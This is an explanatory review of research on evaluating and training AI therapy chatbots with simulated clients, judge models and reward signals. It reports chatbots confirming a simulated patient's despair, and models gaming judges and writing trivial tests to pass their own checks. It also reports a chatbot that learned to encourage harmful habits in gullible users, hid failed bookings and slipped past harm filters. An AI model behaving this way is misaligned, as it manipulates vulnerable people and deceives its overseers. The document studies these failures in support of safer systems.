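PatientAct splits most of the client's profile into separate memories, each with a trust threshold between 1 and 4. The client's trust starts at 2.5. After each exchange, a model rates how the therapist's reply affected that trust and can raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5. If the therapist asks about a memory whose threshold is above the current trust level, the model playing the client receives only a signal that the subject is uncomfortable. It then selects an emotional reaction and a behavior before writing a reply. If the behavior is resistance, it selects one of seven forms, such as very short answers, a change of subject, hostility, or agreeing with everything without engaging.

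A developer could build the 58-year-old widower this way. Suppose the trust threshold is 2.5 for talking about his bad nights and 3.5 for mentioning that he still lays the table for two. He types "fine", and the helper replies "glad to hear it". His trust falls to 2.25, so even a direct question about sleep now gets a vague answer. The helper would need five small gains in trust to hear about the table. A helper that moves on after "fine" would never learn about the table, and the developer could see this in the transcript.

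### Ratings after fifteen turns

Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with three earlier simulators on 40 written situations, half about depression and half about anxiety. Every simulated client talked to the same AI therapist for 15 turns. Raters with a background in psychology, three per conversation, scored 80 of the 160 conversations from 1 to 5 without knowing which simulator had produced them.

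| Dimension | Question for the raters | Best earlier simulator | PatientAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Does the client stay the same person? | 3.98 | 4.37 |
| Disclosure pacing | Does the client share things at a natural pace? | 3.65 | 4.15 |
| Resistance quality | Does the pushback feel authentic? | 3.15 | 3.82 |
| Emotional authenticity | Are the emotions genuine and proportionate? | 3.83 | 4.15 |
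| Behavioral realism | Does the client resemble a real person in therapy? | 3.52 | 4.15 |

The improvement was smallest for emotion and coherence, which earlier simulators already handled fairly well. Those simulators' main weaknesses were how fast their clients disclosed things and how they pushed back, which made the clients less realistic overall. One simulated client was an older woman who had trouble with her partner and with criticism at work. By the fourth turn, one earlier simulator had her explain that she was "walking on eggshells" for fear of upsetting her partner, while PatientAct had her ask to talk about something else.

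Withholding facts from the model also worked better than instructing it to be reserved. When Sabour and colleagues put the full profile back into the prompt, the rating for resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78, lower than the ratings of all three earlier simulators.

A test before deployment needs simulated clients who react realistically to clumsy advice. The ratings don't show whether these clients would, because the researchers had instructed their AI therapist not to teach techniques or push for a resolution, which made it unusually gentle. The study also included no transcripts of real sessions for comparison, so the rating of 4.15 shows only that the clients seemed realistic to people with psychology training.

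### When the judge is also a model

People can't read thousands of test conversations, so developers often have a language model score them. Sabour and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate all 160 conversations using the same guidelines as the human raters. The human raters put PatientAct first on all five dimensions, but GPT-5.4 did so only for emotional authenticity and realism. For coherence and pacing, it gave higher scores to the simulator whose client had talked about eggshells. For resistance, it gave a higher score to a simulator that people had rated well below PatientAct.

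The model's ratings correlated only 0.09 to 0.37 with the human ones, depending on the dimension. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the human raters agreed only moderately with each other. But when the researchers removed the steps in which PatientAct chooses a reaction and a behavior before writing, GPT-5.4 rated the reduced version higher on all five dimensions, while people rated it lower on all five. That result is harder to attribute to disagreement among the human raters. A developer who relied on the model judge would have removed steps that made the clients more realistic. Sabour and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 may favor text close to the default style of GPT-4o, the related model that played the clients.

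### Fifteen simulated drinkers

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to look for harm. They created 15 patients with alcohol use disorder by combining five types of drinker from a US survey with three degrees of readiness to change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played all of them. Before each reply, it updated ten ratings of the patient's inner state, such as hopelessness and craving. After each session, a model wrote a journal of the patient's following week and decided whether anything bad had happened, such as a relapse, a suicide attempt or quitting treatment.

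The helpers were general models and a commercial chatbot character, not pure imitators of therapists. Two of the four were versions of ChatGPT, one with almost no instructions and one with a detailed prompt for motivational interviewing. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same detailed prompt, and the fourth was the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI. The two controls were a deliberately cruel AI and an official booklet about drinking that the patients "read" in installments.

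Each helper had 30 patients, with some of the 15 appearing more than once, and up to four weekly sessions with each. Of 720 planned sessions, 369 took place, because patients dropped out or died by suicide. All 30 patients of the cruel AI quit after one session. The totals for the others were:

| Helper | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises in sessions | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 217 | 7 | 3 |
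| Gemini, therapy prompt | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, therapy prompt | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The most disturbing failure was co-rumination, in which helper and patient keep going over the same misery without moving toward a solution. One simulated patient compared his state to drowning in a flooded mine. The Character.AI helper continued the metaphor and advised him to feel his way along the walls. He replied that there might be no wall, and after several more rounds that there was no "me" left to do the feeling. In another exchange, a patient described his mind as a torture machine, and the helper agreed. Steenstra and colleagues call this "AI psychosis", and report that in one such conversation the helper finally confirmed the patient's belief that he was worthless, and the simulated patient then killed himself. A test that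 scored single replies could easily miss the problem, because following a client's metaphor is often good practice for a turn or two.

The helpers also handled crises unevenly. Both models with the therapy prompt, which contained a crisis protocol, asked about danger more often than the Character.AI character did. But the ChatGPT and Gemini versions did not differ significantly in how often they tried to calm the situation once a crisis had begun.

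ChatGPT had 362 adverse outcomes with the therapy prompt and 217 without it, so the prompt seems to have made it worse. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist overrode some of the model's general safety training. That is possible, but they didn't test Gemini without the prompt, so it is unclear whether the effect extends beyond ChatGPT. Their statistical test also assumed that adverse outcomes are independent, but one deteriorating patient can have many in a month, so the difference is less certain than the test implies. Gemini did better than ChatGPT with the same prompt, perhaps partly because another Gemini model played the patients.

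### How far to believe the harm

The absolute numbers can't be realistic. Leaving out those assigned to the cruel AI, 13 of 150 simulated patients died by suicide within about a month, including four of the 30 who had only read a public health booklet. No ordinary group of outpatients has a suicide rate close to that. The model that wrote the patients' weeks presumably tended to generate dramatic events rather than dull ones.

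Totals can also mislead because a patient who leaves early has fewer chances to come to harm. The cruel AI's patients had fewer self-harm crises than the real helpers' patients, probably because they quit before they had one. A fairer comparison would divide the outcomes by the number of weeks each patient stayed.

Steenstra and colleagues had six professionals and three graduate students rate the realism of 30 sessions with their simulated patients, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The raters found the journals especially believable, but one compared a patient's language to "a dramatic Disney movie", and another thought that two AIs had got stuck in a loop. The simulated patients also filled in standard questionnaires, and their answers closely matched the traits the researchers had assigned, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. This second check is partly circular, because the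 model received the patient's level of hopelessness in its prompt. The result shows that the model can follow a description, but it doesn't show that hopeless people talk that way.

Steenstra and colleagues argue that a failure counts even if the simulated patient isn't fully realistic. If a helper confirms a simulated patient's delusions, it could do the same with a person, and that is reason enough not to release it. This argument is persuasive about what the helper can do, but it doesn't show how often the helper would do it with real clients. A real client might have dropped the flooded mine metaphor after two messages, whereas a language model can extend it indefinitely.

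### Errors that grow with the conversation

Wang and colleagues give a bound on how misleading a simulated client can be. Let δₜ measure how differently the simulated and the real client would respond at turn t, averaged over the conversations the helper would have with real clients. The same helper talks to both, so only the clients' responses can drive the two conversations apart. These differences add up over the turns just as an imitator's own errors do in Theorem 3.1, which gives Theorem 3.2:

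difference between real and simulated performance ≤ R × Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed over i = 0, …, H − 1.

As before, H is the number of turns and R is the largest reward per turn. If the error per turn is constant, this bound also grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

Suppose the simulated client responds differently from the real one in about 5% of cases (δ = 0.05), the reward for each turn is between 0 and 1, and the helper earns 80% of the possible reward in simulation.

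| Turns | Score in simulation | Largest possible difference | Guaranteed score with real clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 out of 15 | 6 | 6 out of 15 |
| 30 | 24 out of 30 | 23.25 | 0.75 out of 30 |

These are worst cases, and the actual difference could be much smaller. But a simulated session of ordinary length guarantees a developer almost nothing, even if the simulated client is 95% accurate at each turn. Starting the simulation partway through a real conversation and running it for only five turns would lower the maximum difference to 0.75 out of 5. That requires real conversations with the kind of client being simulated, which the developer lacks for newcomers.

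### Why an agreeable client picks the wrong helper

An over-agreeable simulated client inflates the scores of bad helpers most, so the best helper may not come first. Inflation would do little harm if it raised every helper's score by the same amount, because the ranking would not change.

Suppose a developer is comparing two models that might talk to the widower, and counts a session as a success if the client agrees to try something. The hasty model offers tips for managing stress in its first reply. The patient model asks about his days first, and in 30% of sessions it never makes a suggestion. With a simulated client who agrees to every suggestion, the hasty model succeeds in 100% of sessions and the patient one in 70%. Real men like the widower might take up the hasty model's tips in 10% of sessions and agree to something in 40% of the patient model's, in which case the test would select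 the worse model.

This problem is worse in training than in testing, because a model trained by reward against an over-agreeable simulated client will learn whatever wins its agreement. Wang and colleagues give the example of a writing assistant that proposes a bad edit, which a person would reject but an over-agreeable simulated user accepts with a compliment. They also found that simulated users gave away the correct answers contained in their prompts. A helper can then do well without learning to ask the questions it would need with a person who doesn't know the answer.

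### Training the simulated user

Wang and colleagues propose training the simulator on what people actually said. This is behavior cloning with the roles reversed, except that the simulator also receives the correct answer. If the people in the records objected to bad edits, the simulator should learn to object too.

They tested the idea with a small helper model, Gemma-3-4B, on two tasks. In the first, the helper works with a user whose wishes are vague or incomplete to write a document, and is scored by BLEU (out of 100), which measures overlap with a target text. In the second, it tutors a student through a hard math problem, and is scored by the share of problems on which the tutor's final answer is right. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

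| How the helper learned | Document editing | Math |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| Rewards on fixed histories | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Rewards with an untrained simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Rewards with a trained simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

The clearest result is in editing, where practice with the untrained simulator left the helper worse than it was without further training, and practice with the trained simulator removed that loss. The trained simulator's other advantages, over fixed histories in editing and over the untrained simulator in math, are within the variation between runs.

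However, no people took part in these experiments. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the user turns in the simulator's training data, which had 1,860 math conversations and 16,028 editing conversations. The same model then played the user in the final test. Training therefore made the simulator more like the test user, and the helper did better on the test. This supports the theory that a helper does worse when the simulator it practices with differs from the users it later meets, but it doesn't show that the method makes a simulator more like a real person.

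Another weakness of the math score is that it measures whether the tutor reaches the right answer, not whether the student learns anything. In one conversation that Wang and colleagues present as an improvement, the tutor works out the whole solution in its first reply and the simulated student ends the chat. A real student could have copied the solution without understanding it.

### Students who don't ask

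A tutor can also fail because real students hardly talk to it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in math practiced on the Khan Academy platform during daily remedial sessions, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo is built on a general language model and configured to guide students with hints and questions instead of giving answers.

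Almost all students (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once. But in the second year, for which Oreopoulos and Low have the messages, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers to Khanmigo's questions, or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

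The program as a whole raised math scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That is close to what practice on Khan Academy achieves without an AI tutor, so Khanmigo may have contributed little.

Simulated students are far more talkative than the students in Tennessee. Wang and colleagues sensibly tried to make theirs realistic by instructing them to be vague, make little effort and sometimes get things wrong. But they still always opened the conversation and kept replying until they had reached their goal or judged that the tutor couldn't help. In one chat, a simulated student asked whether squaring both sides of an inequality is always valid. A tutor can do a lot with that question, but many of the students in Tennessee would have typed "5" or nothing. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since the simulated students worked on harder problems and nobody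 has tested Khanmigo on both.

This difference can make a tutor much less effective with real students than in the test. Suppose a tutor clears up 60% of mistakes with simulated students who always ask for help. If it did equally well whenever a real student wrote to it, it would clear up the mistakes in about 10% of the median student's sessions (0.17 × 0.60). Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover this loss, because it assumes that real and simulated conversations start the same way.

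Training a simulator on real chats wouldn't fix this either, since chat records include only students who wrote something. A developer would also need the exercise records, as Oreopoulos and Low had, to see how often students made a mistake and said nothing. A counseling service has a similar gap if it keeps the conversations but doesn't count the people who opened the app and left without writing anything.

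In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo's chat to open by default, and it later redesigned the tutor to start automatically during practice. These changes may reach more students, but Khanmigo will also talk to more students who never wanted to talk to it, and the old chats contain the least information about them.

### What a pass is worth

When a helper fails with a simulated client, the developer learns what to fix. A pass is harder to interpret, even if the simulated clients are perfectly realistic. If a helper gets through 30 conversations with randomly chosen clients without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). Steenstra and colleagues chose their 30 simulated patients in proportion to how common each type of drinker is, so only three were of the rarest and most severely ill type. After three conversations without a serious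 failure, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 63%. The developer can easily solve this part of the problem by running a few hundred more conversations with severely ill simulated patients.

More runs don't make the simulated patient more like a real one, though. PatientAct draws its clients' backgrounds from US population statistics, and Sabour and colleagues tested it only in English and only on depression and anxiety. They warn that its profiles may underrepresent how people outside the West experience distress. A developer can write a profile of the woman whose father has forbidden her to take the job, but a model generates her replies. If that model was trained mostly on American conversations, the simulated woman may accept the helper's advice about setting boundaries as an American client might, and the test would then record a success.

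Repeating the test with other models helps only if they were trained on data from different people. A better check is to show the simulated conversations to women from similar families and ask them what they would have written instead. In correcting the client's side of the conversation, they would be the experts who relabel it. The developer would also learn whether they would have told a chatbot about their fathers at all.

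## TherapyGym: training on scores for whole sessions

Developers can also train a helper on simulated clients if a person or program scores the conversations. Session-level feedback gives each whole conversation one score. As in DAgger, the model learns from conversations it has led, including those it has handled badly, but it receives a number instead of the reply an expert would have written. Training also ignores what happens to the client after the session. This approach could be a compromise between copying experts, which ignores what a reply leads to, and rewarding a model for its effect on people's lives.

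### Who gives the score

How far training on session scores avoids optimizing for outcomes depends on who gives the scores. A supervisor who reads the transcript of the 58-year-old widower's session with a chatbot might mark the chatbot down because it never asked what he wanted to talk about. She is judging its conduct, so her mark would be the same whether or not he later recovered.

The widower could score the session himself. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal*, a study of therapy in the Philippines, had clients rate from 1 to 5 how helpful and valuable a session was and how effective it was overall. Only he knows how the session felt to him, but the chatbot also influences the rating he gives, so training a model to raise that rating teaches it to win his approval.

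Six weeks later, his score on a depression questionnaire has fallen from 18 to 12. The score measures a change in the person, which is the purpose of therapy, but he may have improved because his daughter started visiting on Sundays.

### How the training works

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford University system that uses an observer's score taken from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. Supervisors use this scale to assess a therapist's fidelity, meaning how closely and skillfully the therapist carries out a type of treatment. It covers 11 skills of cognitive behavioral therapy, each rated from 0 to 6, including setting an agenda, understanding the patient, assigning homework and guided discovery, in which the therapist's questions help patients reach their own conclusions. The researchers added four yes-or-no safety flags for recommending medication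 and for failing to address a crisis, abuse or a severe problem with daily functioning.

During training, a language model scores the sessions. To check how well language models do this, Huang and colleagues collected 116 conversations between a simulated patient and various AI therapists, with five messages from each side. Two licensed practitioners gave them 1,270 ratings. They both rated about a fifth of the conversations, and on those their agreement averaged 0.52 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed least on guided discovery (0.23) and the application of therapy techniques (0.35), so the researchers left both skills out of the training score. A model learns little from a noisy score, but many supervisors would consider these two skills central to the treatment.

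The best judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a scoring guide and examples in its prompt. Its rankings of the conversations had an average correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' rankings across the remaining nine skills, close to the 0.58 between the two practitioners across all 11. Claude's correlation with the practitioners ranged from 0.30 for setting an agenda to 0.67 for collaboration.

The reward for a conversation is

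R = Σ wᵢ (sᵢ / 6) − Σ λⱼ fⱼ,

where sᵢ is the judge's score for skill i, and fⱼ is 1 if the judge raises safety flag j and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights w and the penalties λ.

TherapyGym trained Qwen3-4B, a small general model rather than one that imitates therapists. It automatically expanded 106 patient profiles to 13,093, and another small model played the patients. Qwen held four conversations with each patient, and the training method, GRPO, compared their rewards. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the best conversation is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, so training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in it and lowers the probability of everything it wrote in the worst one.

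A careless remark in the best conversation therefore gets the same credit as the good replies around it. Over thousands of conversations these errors should average out, as long as careless remarks tend to lower the judge's score. The comparison requires a simulated patient, because a real client can't repeat a first session four times.

### What improved

Once training was complete, licensed clinicians rated conversations without knowing which model had produced them. The table gives average skill scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and the share of possible safety flags that the raters raised.

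| Measure | Rater | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Clinicians | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Skill | AI judge | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Safety flags | Clinicians | 38% | 20% |
| Safety flags | AI judge | 38% | 13% |

An average of 0.60 corresponds to 3.6 on the original scale, a little above "satisfactory". The clinicians' ratings are the strongest evidence in the study, because they show that the model didn't just learn to get high scores from the judge. The gains were uneven. The score for focusing on key thoughts and behaviors rose from 0.04 to 0.67, while the score for homework reached only 0.27.

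All the rates for individual safety flags are multiples of 0.1, which suggests that the test used only ten conversations per model. If so, the clinicians raised 15 of 40 possible flags before training and 8 afterwards. The judge raised 15 before and 5 afterwards, so it may have missed some problems that the clinicians saw. These numbers are too small to confirm that, but a model trained against a judge would probably improve most on the errors that the judge can detect.

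The starting score was also low. In a separate test, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.78 on the judge's scores without any of this training, so a developer could have got a higher score by choosing a larger model. Huang and colleagues don't appear to have tried putting the scoring guide in Qwen's own prompt, which would take less compute than training.

When Huang and colleagues trained a model without the safety penalty, the judge raised 43% of the possible flags, compared with 13% for the model trained with it. The judge flagged a failure to address a crisis in 70% of the conversations. Yet the model trained without the penalty scored higher for understanding the patient (0.87 versus 0.77). Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to "game" the skill scores. Unless the developer penalizes overlooking an emergency, a judge can evidently give high marks for understanding to an AI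 therapist that does so.

A before-and-after example on the TherapyGym project page shows both the benefit and a possible danger. The patient describes recoiling as if about to get hurt again. The untrained model offers reassurance, while the trained one asks what thought comes up at that moment. Later, the trained model suggests sitting with someone called Ivan for five minutes without talking, a concrete, modest exercise of the kind that scores well on the scale. But the example doesn't show the model asking who had hurt the patient, or whether it was Ivan. Clinicians flagged failures to address abuse at a rate of 20% both before and after training.

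### Does good technique help clients?

Training on fidelity makes sense if clients do better when their therapists score well on it. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies. It distinguished adherence, how much a therapist uses the prescribed techniques, from competence, how skillfully the therapist uses them.

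They found no significant link between adherence and outcome. Competence had a correlation of 0.17 with outcome, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in how patients fared. This correlation was significant only in studies that ignored which patients shared a therapist, so it may partly reflect therapists who get better results for other reasons. Measures of integrity, which combine adherence and competence, had correlations of 0.15 and 0.23, depending on the type of study. In therapy for children and adolescents, Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a correlation of 0.096 for adherence, or less than 1% of the variation.

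The evidence linking competence to outcomes is stronger for cognitive behavioral therapy, the treatment TherapyGym targets. Power and colleagues cite a review of seven studies that found correlations between competence and outcome of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) also found that more competent therapy predicted greater improvement. However, a more recent study of routine psychiatric care found no evidence that either adherence or competence was linked to outcomes, according to ConsultantLive's *Study Finds No Link Between Therapist CBT Skill and Patient Outcomes*.

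These correlations probably understate the value of basic technique. The studies mostly compare trained therapists with each other, whereas Qwen started near the bottom of the scale. When therapists adapt to each client, the correlation can also miss a real benefit, as in the example of homework that helps only some clients. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes* describes a study in which competence had no steady relationship with outcome, but the top 10% of therapists did better than the rest and the bottom 10% did worst. A fidelity score may therefore be more useful for catching bad sessions than for choosing between two decent ones. GRPO uses the score for both, because it rewards the best of four conversations even when all four are good.

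A fidelity score can also favor the wrong session for an unusual client. Suppose one model spends its five replies getting the widower to talk about his nights. It scores 0 on two skills because it sets no agenda and assigns no homework, and 0.8 on the other seven, for an average of 0.62. Another model follows the standard steps adequately and scores 0.65 on all nine. If the skills are weighted equally, training favors the second model, even if the widower never comes back to it. The therapist who told a boy to get his dirty shoes off the couch would also risk a low score, because the scale gives 0 for interpersonal effectiveness to therapists who seem hostile or demeaning.

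The scale is more than a checklist, however, because the top score for interpersonal effectiveness requires warmth and professionalism "appropriate for this particular patient in this session". But the judge in TherapyGym has only the transcript as a source of information about the patient. Since the patients are simulated, a developer could also give the judge the patient's profile, so that it could recognize a good reason for departing from the manual. With real clients, the judge would often lack that information.

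### When clients score the session

Many human therapists already ask clients for scores. *Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry; a randomised controlled trial* describes a widely used system in which clients answer four questions about how they are doing and four about their working alliance with the therapist. Tracking clients' progress with such questionnaires throughout treatment is called routine outcome monitoring. More advanced versions compare a client's symptoms with the course expected based on earlier clients and warn the therapist when progress is poor.

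Therapists need the warning because they can miss patients who are getting worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians expected 3 of 550 patients to get worse, and 40 did. The largest meta-analysis it reviews covers 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Treatment with feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations more than treatment without it, and patients were less likely to drop out. In some analyses, the benefit for patients who weren't progressing well was 0.35 to 0.49 standard deviations when therapists also received tools for working out what was wrong.

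Even the small average benefit is uncertain. The questionnaire that informed the therapist was often also the main measure of success, so part of the benefit may come from patients learning to give more favorable answers. Some studies of patients with severe disorders found no benefit or possible harm. An earlier meta-analysis, which *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* summarizes, found a short-term benefit of 0.10 but couldn't confirm it at follow-up.

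In this practice, the therapist uses the score to decide what to do next with that client. A chatbot could do the same. If the widower indicates that the session didn't cover what he wanted to discuss, the service can include his answer in the model's input next time, and the model can start by asking about it. This conditions the model on user features rather than training it to obtain high scores.

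Training on clients' scores is riskier, partly because clients rate generously. According to *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, clients' ratings of the alliance often cluster near the top of the scale early in therapy. If all four of a simulated client's sessions earned a 5, the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. If three earned a 5 and one earned a 4.9, perhaps because of a single compliment, the 4.9 would be about 1.7 standard deviations below the average, and training would push the model away from that session almost as hard as if it had earned a 1.

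Scoring a model at the end of a session doesn't prevent flattery. The client fills in the form before finding out whether the advice works, when a pleasant conversation has the most influence on the answer. Alliance ratings correlate with outcome at about 0.30, compared with 0.17 for competence. They may still not be the better training signal, because the 0.30 comes from human therapists who hadn't been trained to maximize the rating. A model that learned to raise the rating by flattery could weaken or destroy the correlation.

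### Approving one reply at a time

The reward can also stop much sooner than the end of the session. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for AI systems in general, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions that maximize the current reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA trains it to maximize only

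rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for an action and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the long run. The overseer looks ahead on the model's behalf, so the model gains nothing in training from plans whose value the overseer can't see.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned one reward for correct tests and another when the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. MONA used the same rewards but gave the model no credit at the test-writing stage for the program's later success. The model trained with MONA earned less reward overall, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

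A therapist model could use the same trick. The rating scale gives top marks to a therapist who sets an agenda with clear priorities and then follows it. A model could learn to suggest an easy agenda, such as relaxing before bed, and follow it perfectly while the widower's grief never comes up. If this raised the total score, TherapyGym's training would encourage it, because the opening reply gets credit for the whole session. With MONA, a supervisor would score the opening reply by how much she expected that agenda to help the widower over the coming months, so the model would gain nothing from making the rest of the session easier for itself.

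TherapyGym already has a similar protection between sessions. It doesn't reward the model for a second session, so training doesn't encourage the model to leave a client worried enough to return. MONA would extend that protection to each reply.

A model trained with MONA can't learn effective strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose Move 37 at first looked like a blunder to top players. In therapy, a remark that seems pointless in the first session but helps in the sixth would earn little approval. Someone also has to judge every reply instead of every session. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking, meaning behavior that earns a high reward in ways the developers didn't want.

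MONA also doesn't prevent flattery, because a model can flatter someone in a single reply. If the supervisor likes warm replies, the model will learn to write them whether or not they help.

The overseer must also give approval without seeing what the action led to. In another experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a second, fixed model made a decision from each summary. When Farquhar and colleagues based their approval on that decision, the trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. TherapyGym's judge has a similar weakness because it also reads the patient's messages. If a patient writes "that really helps", the judge may score the therapist model higher, and the model can learn to elicit thanks.

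Hiding the client's reaction from the supervisor removes that incentive but can make a bad reply harder to recognize. "Glad to hear it" looks harmless after the widower's first "fine", but much less so after he has typed "fine" five more times. Farquhar and colleagues mention a rival proposal to show raters the simulated consequences of a reply, which is meant to expose flattery but brings back the risk of schemes that span several replies. A service could instead train only on scores that supervisors give before they see the reaction, then show them how the conversation went so that they judge the next conversation better.

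## A simulated therapy chatbot trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a therapy chatbot on ratings from the simulated users it was talking to, whereas TherapyGym's scores came from a judge outside the conversation. They also gave the chatbot a short profile of each user. It learned to give harmful replies to users who would rate them highly and to behave well with the rest.

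The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small general model with safety training, instructed to act as a therapist rather than trained to imitate therapists. It gave almost no harmful replies in this role before it was trained on ratings, so the later ones came from that training.

### Two kinds of user

Each therapy conversation had a profile, one message from the user and one reply. The user described one of 12 problems, such as smoking, gambling or anger. The profile looked like a therapist's notes from earlier sessions, with the user's age, occupation, history, habits of thought and character traits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 76,800 of these openings.

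Williams and colleagues call some of the users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. These users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit they were struggling with. The other users were independent and preferred sound advice.

Training repeated a loop:

1. The chatbot replies to a new batch of users.
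2. A second copy of Llama plays each user and rates the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down.
4. The training method, KTO, makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The loop ended when the ratings stopped rising. KTO suits companies because it can learn from a thumbs up or down on a single reply, whereas many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message.

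The researchers also built three settings outside therapy. In these, and in a first version of the therapy setting, bad behavior could win any user's approval.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy conversations | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
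| Advice about a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

### When only 2% of users can be won over

Few real clients would thank a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers reduced the share of gameable users in the therapy setting. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

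A group this small can matter because the model was trained only on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. The positive examples were the top sixteenth, or 6.25%, of conversations. If harmful replies to gameable users earned the highest ratings of all, they could make up as much as 2 / 6.25 = 32% of those examples.

The model could learn to target gameable users without a description of their character. In further tests, half the users were gameable, and the researchers varied how the two types differed. When the only sign of a user's type was a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the model learned the harmful behavior faster than when it was given a description of their character. Williams and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model may be especially careful with someone described as gullible, so it takes longer to discover that harmful replies are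 rewarded. Withholding sensitive traits from a profile is therefore weak protection if a harmless-looking trait is correlated with them.

Removing the profile didn't stop the model from targeting gameable users either. When the user's message contained only subtle clues, the model struggled to tell gameable users from the others in one exchange but managed it in two. When both types opened with identical messages and differed only in their reactions, 75% of conversations with gameable users became harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with the others.

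### How a profile turns approval into targeting

Suppose users would give these average ratings:

| Users | Helpful reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable (2%) | 5 | 9 |
| Others (98%) | 8 | 2 |

A model that can't tell users apart has to treat them all alike. Helpful replies then get an average rating of 7.94 and harmful ones 2.14, so training on approval produces a well-behaved model. A model that can identify the gameable users gets an average of 8.02 by harming them and helping everyone else. To the developer, the 0.08 increase looks like a slight improvement in the service.

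More generally, let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model knows about them. The harmful reply gains 4 points with a gameable user and loses 6 with anyone else, so it earns more approval on average when

4q > 6(1 − q), or q > 0.6.

Without any information about users, q is 0.02 for everybody. Suppose a detail in the profile is true of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. For people with that detail, q rises to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098) = 0.65, which is high enough for the harmful reply to earn more approval on average. About a third of the people who receive it would not like it.

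The same information also makes good help possible. An intake form that separates grieving clients from those ready for homework works the same way, by moving the probability estimated for a given client away from the average. Whether the model uses this information to help or to exploit depends on what training rewards. Shortening the model's planning horizon wouldn't have changed the outcome in the therapy setting, because each conversation ended after one reply.

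An imitator given the same profiles has a loss that doesn't depend on whether the client likes the reply, so training would teach it to flatter dependent clients only if the therapists it copies had done so.

That protection disappears if ratings determine which conversations the model imitates. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues replaced KTO with supervised training on the best-rated conversations. The model developed similar harmful behavior, though more slowly and less reliably.

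### Remedies that hid the problem

The researchers added examples from two public safety datasets to each round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behavior didn't fall much.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. To identify them, they tried a simple question about harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

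In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations. The model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all. The filter missed much of this subtler behavior, even though it had explicit instructions that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

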